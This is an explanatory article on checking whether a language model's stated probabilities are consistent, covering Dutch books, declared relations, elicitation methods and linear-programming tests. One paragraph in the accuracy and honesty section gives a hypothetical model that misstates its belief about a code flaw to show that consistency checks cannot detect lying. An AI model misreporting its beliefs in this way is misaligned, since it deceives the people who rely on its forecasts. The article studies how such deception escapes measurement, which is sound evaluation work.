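# Checking whether an AI's probabilities over very many joint outcomes are consistent, and where the checks fall short

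## What it means for an AI's beliefs to be consistent

People ask language models for probabilities, such as how likely a party is to win an election or a piece of code is to contain a security flaw. Almost any single answer could be right, but several answers can contradict each other, as when a model gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation. A consistency check looks for such contradictions. The tester collects a model's probabilities for a set of related questions, writes down the logical links between the questions, and works out whether a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all the numbers. The tester can check a small set by hand, but a few hundred questions can have too many combinations of outcomes to list. The tester then needs a method that avoids listing them or has to settle for a partial test.

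### Events, worlds and joint distributions

An event is something that will turn out either true or false. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician whose work underlies this subject, added the practical condition that everyone must agree in advance on what would settle whether it is true (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014, *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*). "The statistics office will report growth above 1% for 2027" meets that condition, but "The economy will do well" does not.

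A world is one complete way things could turn out, with a value of true or false for every event. A joint distribution gives each world a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. Here is a joint distribution over two events, a summer drought and a rise in the price of wheat.

| Drought | Wheat price rises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.24 |
| yes | no | 0.06 |
| no | yes | 0.21 |
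| no | no | 0.49 |

All other probabilities can be calculated from these weights by adding and dividing. The probability of a drought is the total weight of the worlds with a drought, 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. This is a marginal, a probability that the joint distribution gives to one event or a small group of events. The conditional probability of a price rise given a drought is the weight of the worlds with both, divided by that total, which is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

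The problem is the number of rows, which doubles with each added event. Ten events give 1,024 worlds, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Logical links between events reduce the number of worlds, sometimes drastically. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) sort a stock's return on a given day into four ranges and ask a model about 14 events built from them, such as "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". If the events were unrelated, there would be 16,384 worlds, but there are only four because the return can land in only one range. A logical link that the tester assumes to hold is called a declared relation, and every world must satisfy all the declared relations.

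### The Dutch book and de Finetti's theorem

Stated probabilities are consistent when at least one distribution over the worlds reproduces them all. Much of the literature calls such probabilities "coherent".

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. The declared relation is that they cannot both win, which leaves three worlds (one party wins, the other wins, or neither does). Each probability can be treated as the price, in dollars, of a ticket that pays $1 if that party wins. If the model must trade at its own prices, a bettor can sell it one ticket on each party for a total of $1.20. The bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents if either party wins, and keeps the full $1.20 if neither does. A set of bets that makes money for the bettor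 in every world is called a Dutch book.

In this example, the bettor gains at least 20 cents on a total stake of two dollars, or 0.10 per dollar staked. This figure is the guaranteed profit, which can be computed in general with a linear program. It is also how much the probabilities must change to become consistent. Lowering both parties by 0.10, to 50%, removes the contradiction, and any other repair must change at least one of them by more than that.

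Without the declared relation, there would be no inconsistency to repair. A model that gives 60% to a drought and 60% to a rise in wheat prices is consistent, since both can happen. The contradiction depends on both the numbers and the relation, so a mistake in the relation produces a false alarm.

Stated probabilities are consistent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. This is de Finetti's theorem, which testers usually trace to his *La prévision* (1937).

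Suppose first that some distribution reproduces the stated probabilities. Write $p_i$ for the probability of event $i$, $b_i$ for the bettor's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $v_i(w)$ for 1 if the event is true in world $w$ and 0 if it is false. The bettor's profit in world $w$ is

$$\sum_i b_i \,(v_i(w) - p_i).$$

When this profit is averaged over the worlds using the distribution's weights, each $v_i(w)$ averages to exactly $p_i$. Every term therefore vanishes and the average profit is zero, so the profit cannot be positive in every world.

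The other half uses geometry. Each world is a point with one coordinate per event, which is 1 if the event happens in that world and 0 if it doesn't. The consistent lists of probabilities are the weighted averages of these points, and together they fill a solid shape with worlds at its corners. In the election example, the corners are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the shape is a triangle, and the model's answer, (0.6, 0.6), lies outside it. A flat surface always separates such a shape from a point outside it, and here the line $x + y = 1.1$ is one. The coefficients of that surface, with the right sign, are the stakes of a Dutch book, which in this case are one ticket sold on each party.

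Flaminio and colleagues credit both halves of the Dutch book theorem to a 1931 paper by de Finetti, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the proof that consistent probabilities are safe from a sure loss to Kemeny and Lehman, who worked independently in 1955.

The theorem is useful for testing because it holds in both directions. A checklist of particular rules, such as "the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1", can miss a contradiction that no rule on the list covers. But if the guaranteed profit is zero, no further test of the same answers could find an inconsistency, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out. This result covers only those answers, and adding more events can raise the guaranteed profit or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

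A tester can use bets purely to measure inconsistency, and nobody has to place them. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether exposure to a sure loss makes a person irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the objections that one can decline to bet and that a bookmaker who reversed every bet would give the inconsistent bettor a sure gain. These objections challenge a theory of rationality but don't affect the mathematics.

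One worry from that debate also applies to testing an AI. If someone cannot tell whether a statement is a logical truth, giving it 50% seems sensible, but if it is one, they are open to a Dutch book. Similarly, if a tester specifies a relation between outcomes that takes a difficult proof to establish, and the AI's probabilities violate it, the tester will record an inconsistency even though most people would consider it ordinary ignorance.

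### Sampled beliefs and stated beliefs

Two quite different things go by the name of a language model's beliefs, and only one of them needs a consistency check.

A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after the text so far. Multiply these along a text, including the marker that ends it, and the result is a probability for the whole string:

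$$p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1})\, p(\text{end} \mid x_1 \dots x_n).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it makes the model's sampling behaviour a single distribution over strings. The one technical loophole is that some probability can go to text that never ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes a toy model whose finite strings have a total probability of only one third for this reason. It also proves that models built on the transformer, the standard design for large language models, never lose probability this way. The sampled distribution is therefore consistent by construction, and testing it would be pointless.

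A language model gives a probability distribution over strings, but the overseer wants the probabilities of events, such as election results. Suppose a model replies "Yes" with probability 0.6 both to "Will the party win?" and to "Will the party fail to win?" These probabilities conflict only when someone reads the probability of "Yes" as the probability of the event in the question. As probabilities of strings, they are compatible because they concern replies to two different prompts.

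The alternative is to ask the model for a number. A reply of "70%" is also sampled text. Nothing in how the model works makes that number consistent with the one it gives for the negation in another conversation, or with how often it would say "Yes" if asked directly.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin biased towards heads to explain why a model's stated probability and its sampling frequency have good reasons to differ. A model trained to imitate text will say "heads" as often as writers do, and writers favour heads for reasons unrelated to this coin. A model trained to give correct answers should say "heads" every time, because that guess is right most often. The frequency of "heads" doesn't equal the coin's bias in either case, so a model can give the bias correctly only by stating it.

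A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. In all three families of open models they tested, training the models to follow instructions made their sampling worse.

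The probabilities an AI states are not marginals of the distribution it samples from, and they may not be marginals of any distribution. Consistency checks normally examine these stated probabilities, but some testers instead read a probability off the first token of a yes-or-no reply. Readers of a test result need to know which kind the tester used. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tried both on one model and measured more than twice as much inconsistency with first-token probabilities.

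Whether either counts as a belief is a separate dispute. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because nothing in that training makes truth the standard for its internal states, though training that rewards truthful answers can. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether one hidden number per case can predict a model's replies to 16 differently worded requests for a judgement or a decision. For the most capable models it predicts them well, and the stated probability is a fairly good measure of that number. This is some evidence that testing stated probabilities tests something that also bears on a model's other judgements and decisions, at least for strong models on the kinds of question they tried.

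### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Consistency is a modest virtue, and it is easy to credit it with more than it delivers.

Consistency does not require accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd but perfectly consistent, because a probability distribution with all its weight on the world where that happens reproduces every answer the forecaster would give.

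A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen. A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day, every day, in a town where it rains three days in ten, is consistent but badly calibrated. A model can also be calibrated but inconsistent. Suppose it rains on half the days, and a model always answers 50% when asked whether it will rain. When asked whether it will stay dry, it answers 100% on the days that turn out dry and 0% on the others. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, yet on any given day the two answers add up to 150% or 50%. Evaluations that ask every question in a single form cannot detect this inconsistency, and Li and colleagues set out to fill that gap.

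Honesty means reporting what one believes, so testing it requires evidence of the belief beyond the report. As Smolin and Wilder note, deception makes sense only relative to a belief. Suppose a model's other behaviour shows that it believes a program is almost certainly flawed, but it reports a 5% chance of a flaw and a 95% chance of none. The two probabilities are consistent because they sum to 100%, but they misstate what the model believes. A consistency check would therefore pass a liar whose answers fit together and fail a sincere but muddled speaker.

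### How hard the check is

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether a finite list of stated probabilities is consistent probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT, and it is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is satisfiability, the older problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a given logical formula in $n$ true-or-false variables true. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking a proposed one is quick. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

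"Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For 300 events, a method whose steps grow as the cube needs about 27 million steps, while going through every world takes about 2 × 10^90. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. For PSAT, the short proof of a "yes" is a witness, a short list of worlds with weights that reproduce the stated probabilities. No comparably short proof is known for every "no". NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual lists are easy to settle.

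A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the assignments that make a formula true, whereas satisfiability only requires deciding whether there is one. Computing a probability often amounts to this kind of counting. If all $2^n$ worlds have equal weight, the probability of a formula is the number of worlds in which it holds, divided by $2^n$. So even an AI system built around a single valid joint distribution may have no quick way to compute the marginals it is asked for.

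Until October 2026, most researchers believed that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false, as Cook (2026) reported for a general audience in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm that also counts solutions. OpenAI announced another refutation that month. Neither result gives a polynomial-time algorithm, and neither is likely to give testers faster software yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

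### Checking without an answer key

An overseer usually judges a forecaster by waiting to see what happens or by asking someone who knows. Neither works for an event ten years away or a question that no available expert can answer, and people would most like to rely on a capable AI in those cases.

A consistency check needs only the model's own answers and the declared relations. If a model gives both parties a 60% chance of winning an election, an overseer who knows nothing about politics can tell before the vote that at least one of those probabilities is wrong. Inconsistency also causes practical problems. Li and colleagues describe automated systems that act whenever a probability crosses a threshold. If the model's answers to a claim and its negation are inconsistent, what the system does depends on the question's wording. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions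 that resolve in 2028, which can be used to test forecasters now.

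## Choosing the questions and the logical relations to test

A language model answers questions in sentences, but a consistency check needs a finite list of numbers with known relations between them. To set up the check, the tester picks the events, decides how to ask about them, and specifies which combinations of outcomes are possible. Each of these choices can hide a real inconsistency or make consistent probabilities look inconsistent.

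### Which events to ask about

The safest events to ask about are ranges of a number, because the logical relations among them hold by definition. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, use 14 questions about four ranges of a stock's return. But results on stock returns are poor evidence about a model's answers on wars or court cases.

Paleka and colleagues chose breadth instead. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated more from news articles, and combined them into small sets whose answers constrain each other. These are six of the ten relations they test.

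| Relation | Questions | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | The two add up to 1 |
| Same meaning | A; A reworded | The two are equal |
| Implication | A; B, where A implies B | A is no more likely than B |
| Conjunction | A; B; both | "Both" is at most the smaller of A and B, and at least A + B − 1 |
| And-or | A; B; both; at least one | A + B = both + at least one |
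| Conditional | A; B given A; both | A × (B given A) = both |

Pairing questions at random produces absurd conditional questions, such as the value of SpaceX given a jump in Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model's answers to those are weak evidence of how it answers sensible ones. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a language model score 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the 200 highest-scoring ones for each relation.

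Some relations are also too easy to satisfy. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies the relations in the first five rows of the table and fails only the last. It fails badly on the four return ranges, where its answers add up to 200% and the guaranteed profit is 0.25. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 cause a similar problem, because they leave little room for a visible conflict. Potash (2026) kept only questions whose correct answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9 in *Latent Coherence*.

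### Conjunctions and conditionals

Questions about single events can leave much untested. If a tester asks about the ranges of two stocks separately, no logical relation links one stock to the other, and the guaranteed profit is the larger of the guaranteed profits from each stock alone. Conjunctions such as "stock A falls in the bottom range and stock B in the top one" link the two, but a single conjunction is a weak test. If each event has a probability of 50%, any answer from 0% to 50% is acceptable for both together. The test is much stricter if the tester asks about every outcome for stock B alongside the same outcome for stock A, because those answers must add up exactly to the probability of stock A's outcome. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions with and without such a complete sum, and found more inconsistency in the sets that had one.

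Conditional questions matter if people will use the model to reason from evidence. The bookmaker refunds a bet on a conditional question if the condition turns out false, so each of these bets can be won, lost or refunded.

In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so if A has a probability of 10%, the whole sentence has a probability of at least 90%. Most speakers instead use the sentence to talk about how likely B is when A is true. A tester who checks for the logical meaning but asks a question with the everyday meaning will record a violation that is only a misunderstanding. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found large apparent violations on such sentences in all four models tested, and treated these results as exploratory for this reason. Potash's wording is harder to misread: "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the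 following".

### Separate sessions or one prompt

Andrews and Sarkar normally asked each question in a separate session, as happens when different users ask. They also tested grouped questions on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Asking about an event and its complement together reduced the inconsistency. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated it, leaving about as much as rounding would produce.

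A single prompt therefore tests whether a model can fill in a consistent table when it sees all the entries at once. This test suits a model that will write one report containing many forecasts, but not one that answers thousands of people separately, because it can't detect contradictions between their conversations.

Grouping can also increase inconsistency, as it did when Andrews and Sarkar paired events that were neither complements nor nested. Inconsistency also rose when they merely showed the model a second stock's history, and when they added a note that the asker's phone battery was at 70%. Everything in the prompt except the event should therefore stay the same from question to question, or the tester may measure the effect of the surrounding text.

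### Where the numbers come from

Most testers ask the model to state a number. This works with any model and tests the number users see. The main flaw of this method is rounding. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% moves each answer by up to 0.025, so it can show a guaranteed profit of up to 0.025 even if its unrounded answers are consistent. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers the limit to 0.00005. The software that extracts the number from the reply can also misread it. When Potash reread all the answers with a better extraction rule, 125 of the 1,890 from one model changed.

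An alternative is to read the probability of "Yes" from the first token of the reply, which avoids rounding and gives a full probability from one call. This method can fail without warning, and Dragonevskiy describes three cases. In one, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. In another, a model's reasoning mode used up the token that should have held the answer. In the third, a numbered multiple-choice format produced answers that barely correlated with those from the other formats. Dragonevskiy's filter, which discarded cases where recognised answers received less than half the probability, caught none of these failures, but comparing the same question across formats revealed all three.

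A tester with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from that activity, instead of relying on the model's answers. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. They prefer this to prompting because prompted answers shift with wording and conversation. But because the tester trains the probe, an inconsistency may come from the probe rather than the model, and a consistent probe doesn't show that users get consistent answers. They also use a different standard of consistency, a three-valued logic in which the probability that "Given x, P" is true cannot exceed the probability that P is true. An ordinary conditional probability can exceed the probability of P, since evidence often makes a claim more likely.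 Their figures are therefore not comparable with a guaranteed profit from ordinary bets.

The tester can also ask for a range instead of a single number. Ranges are consistent if some probability distribution fits inside all of them. Suppose a model gives 50–65% for a claim and 40–55% for its negation. The midpoints add up to 105%, but the ranges are consistent because they contain 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%. With ranges, a model doesn't have to give a precise number when it has no basis for one. But a model that answers "0–100%" every time can never fail, so a tester who accepts ranges should report how wide they were.

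### Declared relations

When the questions are ordinary sentences, someone has to read them and judge how they relate. That judgment is usually the weakest premise of the check.

In a chess final between X and Y, "X wins the title" and "Y wins the title" can both be true, though they look exclusive. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi agreed to share the World Blitz title in December 2024. Both statements can also be false, because contests are sometimes cancelled. A well-informed forecaster might therefore give some probability to each of these cases.

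| Outcome | Probability | "X wins" | "Y wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins alone | 0.46 | true | false |
| Y wins alone | 0.40 | false | true |
| They share the title | 0.10 | true | true |
| The final is cancelled | 0.04 | false | false |

Suppose a forecaster gives 56% to "X wins" and 50% to "Y wins", and a tester assumes that both can't happen. The tester sells the forecaster a ticket on each outcome, for $1.06 in total. Each ticket pays $1 if its player wins, so the tester expects to pay out at most $1 and keep at least 6 cents. But if the players share the title, the tester pays $2 and loses 94 cents. The forecaster's probabilities were consistent because they allowed for a shared title, which the tester had wrongly ruled out.

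If the chance of sharing is $s$ and the chance of cancellation is $c$, the two answers add up to $1 + s - c$. A tester who declares that exactly one player must win will see a total above 1 when sharing is more likely than cancellation, and below 1 when it is less likely. If the two are equally likely, the total is exactly 1 and the tester can't detect the mistake from it.

The remedy is to write the awkward cases into the question ("X wins the title outright") or include them as worlds, and then to declare only the relations that the rules guarantee. Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) give an example of a relation that the rules support in *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*. One market asks whether Donald Trump will be impeached, convicted and removed before 20 January 2029, and another asks whether he will leave office before that date. Removal implies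 departure because the deadlines match. The implication would fail if the departure market had an earlier deadline.

Forecasting questions fairly often turn out to have no valid answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that writes forecasting questions, and an expert checked 100 of them after they had closed. Three had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. They put the historical rate of such questions on Metaculus, where people write the questions, at about 8%.

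A question can also leave unclear what it is about, and naming the source that will settle it is an easy precaution. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on the "top-ranked" AI model in which the rules never specified a ranking. Formal disputes are rare, with 1,634 among 529,408 markets in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026). But the odds of a dispute were about five times as high when the analysis found no named source for the result as when an automatic data feed settled it.

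### Relations that language models find

Nobody can compare thousands of questions by hand, so testers have language models propose the relations and screen them. The error rates vary enormously.

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the related questions, then used another model call to reject sets that did not fit the intended relation. In Potash's pipeline, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash split each of 1,500 factual claims into parts that must all be true for the claim to be true, then audited the results and accepted 908. Claude, from a different company, checked those and rejected another 59, about one in fifteen.

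Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, searched about 100,000 events on ten prediction markets for questions with the same meaning or with one implying the other. Software first found the 20 most similar candidates for each question, and a language model then compared their rules. They report a false-positive rate below 2%. But both the software and the human checker missed one false match, between two markets on the highest temperature in New York that used different weather stations, one in Central Park and the other at LaGuardia Airport.

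*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of the prediction market Polymarket, had far worse results with a small open model. The model first described 124 sets of outcomes already known to be exclusive, and got 101 right. It then went through 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections and called 1,576 dependent. An automatic check kept 374 of these, and only 13 survived a strict manual review, which required a group of outcomes in one market to come true exactly when a group in the other did. Many of the rejected pairs were merely correlated, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college. Eight ambiguous markets accounted for 1,469 of the invalid pairs.

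Even a low error rate may not be good enough, because true relations are rare among arbitrary pairs. A 2% false-positive rate over 46,360 pairs would produce about 930 false relations alongside the 13 true ones.

False relations also tend to show up among the largest violations. The guaranteed profit reflects the worst contradiction in the set, and a false relation can produce a large one even if the model is consistent. A tester should therefore read the questions behind the largest violations before concluding that the model is inconsistent. A missing relation, by contrast, can hide a real contradiction because the check then allows worlds that cannot occur.

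### One proposition in two wordings

A model should give the same probability to two wordings that mean the same thing. Suppose it gives 70% to "Will the bill pass?" and 60% to "Will the legislature approve the bill?" A bettor who sells a ticket at the first price and buys one at the second keeps 10 cents whatever happens, or 5 cents per dollar staked. Economists call the underlying rule the law of one price.

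A serious objection to this rule is that wording can be evidence. In the text a model learns from, style is a clue to who is writing, and some kinds of writer are right more often than others. A model that changes its answer when the style changes may be using that clue correctly.

Dragonevskiy accepts the point about the training text but replies that it does not carry over to use. A user who picks English over Russian, or a numbered list over a yes-or-no question, reveals nothing about whether the bill will pass. The rule applies only to wordings that whoever deploys the model has declared equivalent. (Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary training can leave answers dependent on wording.)

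The reply works for changes of format but is weaker for changes that might give the model relevant information, such as a note that the asker feels "really optimistic" about a stock. Even then, the answers to questions that include the note must be consistent with each other, however strong or weak the note is as evidence. A tester who is unsure whether a change is informative can avoid the dispute by keeping it fixed across all the questions.

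### Separating wording noise from persistent inconsistency

Some of the variation between wordings is noise. A model's probabilities may change by a few percentage points each time someone rephrases a question, and a tester who runs only one round of questions can mistake that change for a persistent contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore ignore small violations, using a threshold that corresponds to giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. A threshold is simple, but it also excludes small contradictions that recur every time.

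Potash separates the two by asking the same questions in three wordings. Each case yields a gap $r$, the amount by which two answers that should agree differ. Potash measures gaps in log-odds, but the method works for any gap that can be positive or negative. If $r_{ik}$ is the gap for case $i$ in wording $k$, and $\bar r_i$ is its average over the three wordings, then

$$\text{noise}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik}), \qquad \text{persistent}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\text{noise}^2}{3}.$$

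The subtraction is needed because an average of three noisy gaps still contains a third of the noise variance. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

Here is an invented example with two cases. The gap is the amount by which the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to more than 1.

| Claim | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
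| The party wins | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.0009 |
| There is a drought | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0036 |

The noise variance is the average of the last column, 0.00225. The squared averages are 0.0081 and 0, with a mean of 0.00405. Subtracting a third of the noise variance leaves 0.0033, and the square root of that, about 0.057, is the persistent inconsistency. Without the correction, the root mean square of the six gaps is 0.075. Almost all the persistent part comes from the election question, where every wording gave a total above 1. The totals for the drought question vary around 1, the correct value.

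Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces noise but not persistent inconsistency, so it is useful to measure the two separately. In Potash's results, two models had the same average gap, but the persistent part was more than twice as large for one as for the other. Noise still matters to a user who asks only once, so both figures belong in the results.

The method assumes that errors in different wordings are independent, but Potash's three ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that") are similar. If all three lead to the same misreading, the method will count it as persistent. The guaranteed profit also cannot replace the signed gap in this formula. It is never negative, so noise pushes it up instead of cancelling out. For larger sets of questions, the tester can average each event's answers over the wordings before computing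 the profit. The result is never higher than the average of the separate profits, though some noise remains.

### A result holds only for the questions asked

Suppose a model gives the four return ranges probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. These add up to 100%, and the guaranteed profit is zero. The tester then asks how likely the return is to fall in either of the two middle ranges, and the model gives 70%, although its earlier answers imply 60%. The smallest repair changes every answer by about 0.033, so the guaranteed profit rises from zero to 0.033. The model's probabilities were already inconsistent, but the first four questions could not reveal it.

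Adding questions cannot reduce the profit, because the bettor can place no stake on them. A failure therefore stands however many questions the tester adds, provided the declared relations are true, though a later question can still overturn a pass.

A tester can lower an average over many small checks by adding easy questions. Dragonevskiy fixed the main measure in advance as a median over several kinds of relation, and for one model it was 0.0001. Bets across two formats of the same question still earned an average of 0.064 against that model, because the easy relations had kept the median low despite inconsistencies on the hard ones. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if the tester chooses the questions and their format before seeing any answers, and gives both models the same ones.

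## The exact test and why it does not scale

A tester can use a linear program to determine whether the model's answers are consistent, given the questions and the declared relations. A linear program is the problem of finding the unknown numbers that maximize or minimize a weighted sum, with fixed weights, subject to limits on other such sums. Software routinely solves large linear programs, but this one needs a constraint for every world, and the number of worlds can double with each added event.

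### The table of worlds and the two programs

The tester builds a table with one row for each world that satisfies the declared relations and one column for each question. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that world and 0 if it doesn't. A question about a combination, such as "A and B", gets its own column but adds no worlds, because the values of A and B determine its value.

One program looks for the best Dutch book. As before, $p_i$ is the model's probability for question $i$, $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it, and $v_i(w)$ is its table entry in world $w$. The unknowns are the stakes and the profit $t$ that they guarantee:

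$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i\,(v_i(w) - p_i) \ge t \ \text{ for every world } w, \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

The largest possible $t$ is the guaranteed profit. The tester limits the total stake because doubling every bet doubles the profit. (Solvers don't accept absolute values, so the tester writes each stake as a purchase minus a sale, both at least zero, and limits their sum.) *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which searches for Dutch books against language models, sets no limit and so treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no finding. With the limit, a tester can also compare how inconsistent two sets of answers are.

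The other program looks for the smallest repair. Its unknowns are a weight $\pi(w)$ for each world and a number $\delta$, the largest change that the repair makes to any answer:

$$\text{minimise } \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big|\sum_w \pi(w)\,v_i(w) - p_i\Big| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_w \pi(w) = 1, \quad \pi(w) \ge 0.$$

The two programs always give the same number. To see why the profit can't exceed the repair, take any stakes that guarantee $t$ and any weights that come within $\delta$ of the answers, and write $q_i$ for the marginals of those weights. A profit of at least $t$ in every world is also at least $t$ on average, so

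$$t \;\le\; \sum_w \pi(w) \sum_i b_i\,(v_i(w) - p_i) \;=\; \sum_i b_i\,(q_i - p_i) \;\le\; \delta \sum_i |b_i| \;\le\; \delta.$$

The best profit equals the smallest repair, because the duality theorem of linear programming pairs each maximisation like this one with a minimisation that has the same optimal value. Most solvers return both solutions. If the bets guarantee a profit of 0.04 and the repair changes no answer by more than 0.04, both the Dutch book and the repair are optimal.

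### Three events that cannot fit together

Suppose a model gives 50% to each of three events, A, B and C, and 0% to each pair happening together. With no declared relations, the three events have 8 worlds. The bettor sells tickets on the three single events and buys tickets on the three pairs, with a stake of 1/6 on each ticket.

| World | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Bettor's profit |
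|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Only C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/12 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| *Model's probability* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

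The three sales bring in 3 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the pair tickets cost nothing because the model prices them at zero. If only A happens, the bettor pays out 1/6 and keeps 1/12. If only A and B happen, the bettor pays out 2/6 but collects 1/6 on the pair, which again leaves 1/12. The bettor makes at least 1/12 in every possible outcome.

A repair of size 1/12 is enough to show that no Dutch book can guarantee more than 1/12. One such repair lowers the probability of each single event from 1/2 to 5/12 and raises that of each pair from 0 to 1/12. The repaired numbers are consistent because they come from a distribution that gives 1/4 to each world with exactly one event and 1/12 to each world with exactly two. For instance, the probability of A is 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/12.

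The model's answers about any two of the three events are consistent with each other. A and B can each have a probability of 1/2 and never happen together if B happens exactly when A doesn't. But by the same reasoning, C also happens exactly when A doesn't, so B and C must always happen together. The first five answers therefore require "B and C" to have a probability of 1/2, but the model gave 0.

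A profit of 1/12 looks like an error of about 8 percentage points, but the repair moves six answers by that amount, or 50 points in total. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) adds up the changes instead of taking the largest, which gives this contradiction a score of 1/2. The sum is the same if the repair moves only "B and C", from 0 to 1/2. The guaranteed profit gets smaller when it takes many answers to expose a contradiction, and a tester who compares profits across sets of different sizes should allow for this.

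The guaranteed profit also depends on whether the tester declares a relation to be true or asks for its probability. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, describes a doctor who believes that every patient with a disease has at least two of three genes, though each gene appears in only 60% of patients. These beliefs are inconsistent, because patients would need to average at least two of the genes, but the frequencies give an average of only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Finger includes the hypothesis as three statements with a probability of 100% ("gene 1 or gene 2", and so on) and gives bets that win in all 8 worlds. Scaled to a total stake of 1, they guarantee a profit of 1/30. If the tester instead declares the hypothesis to be true, only four worlds remain and the guaranteed profit doubles to 1/15, because a repair can now change only the three gene frequencies.

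### Ranges and events nobody asked about

If the model answers with ranges, the repair program needs one small change. For a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the constraint becomes

$$l_i - \delta \;\le\; \sum_w \pi(w)\,v_i(w) \;\le\; u_i + \delta.$$

In the betting program, the bettor now buys tickets at the top of each range and sells them at the bottom, as a customer does at a currency exchange.

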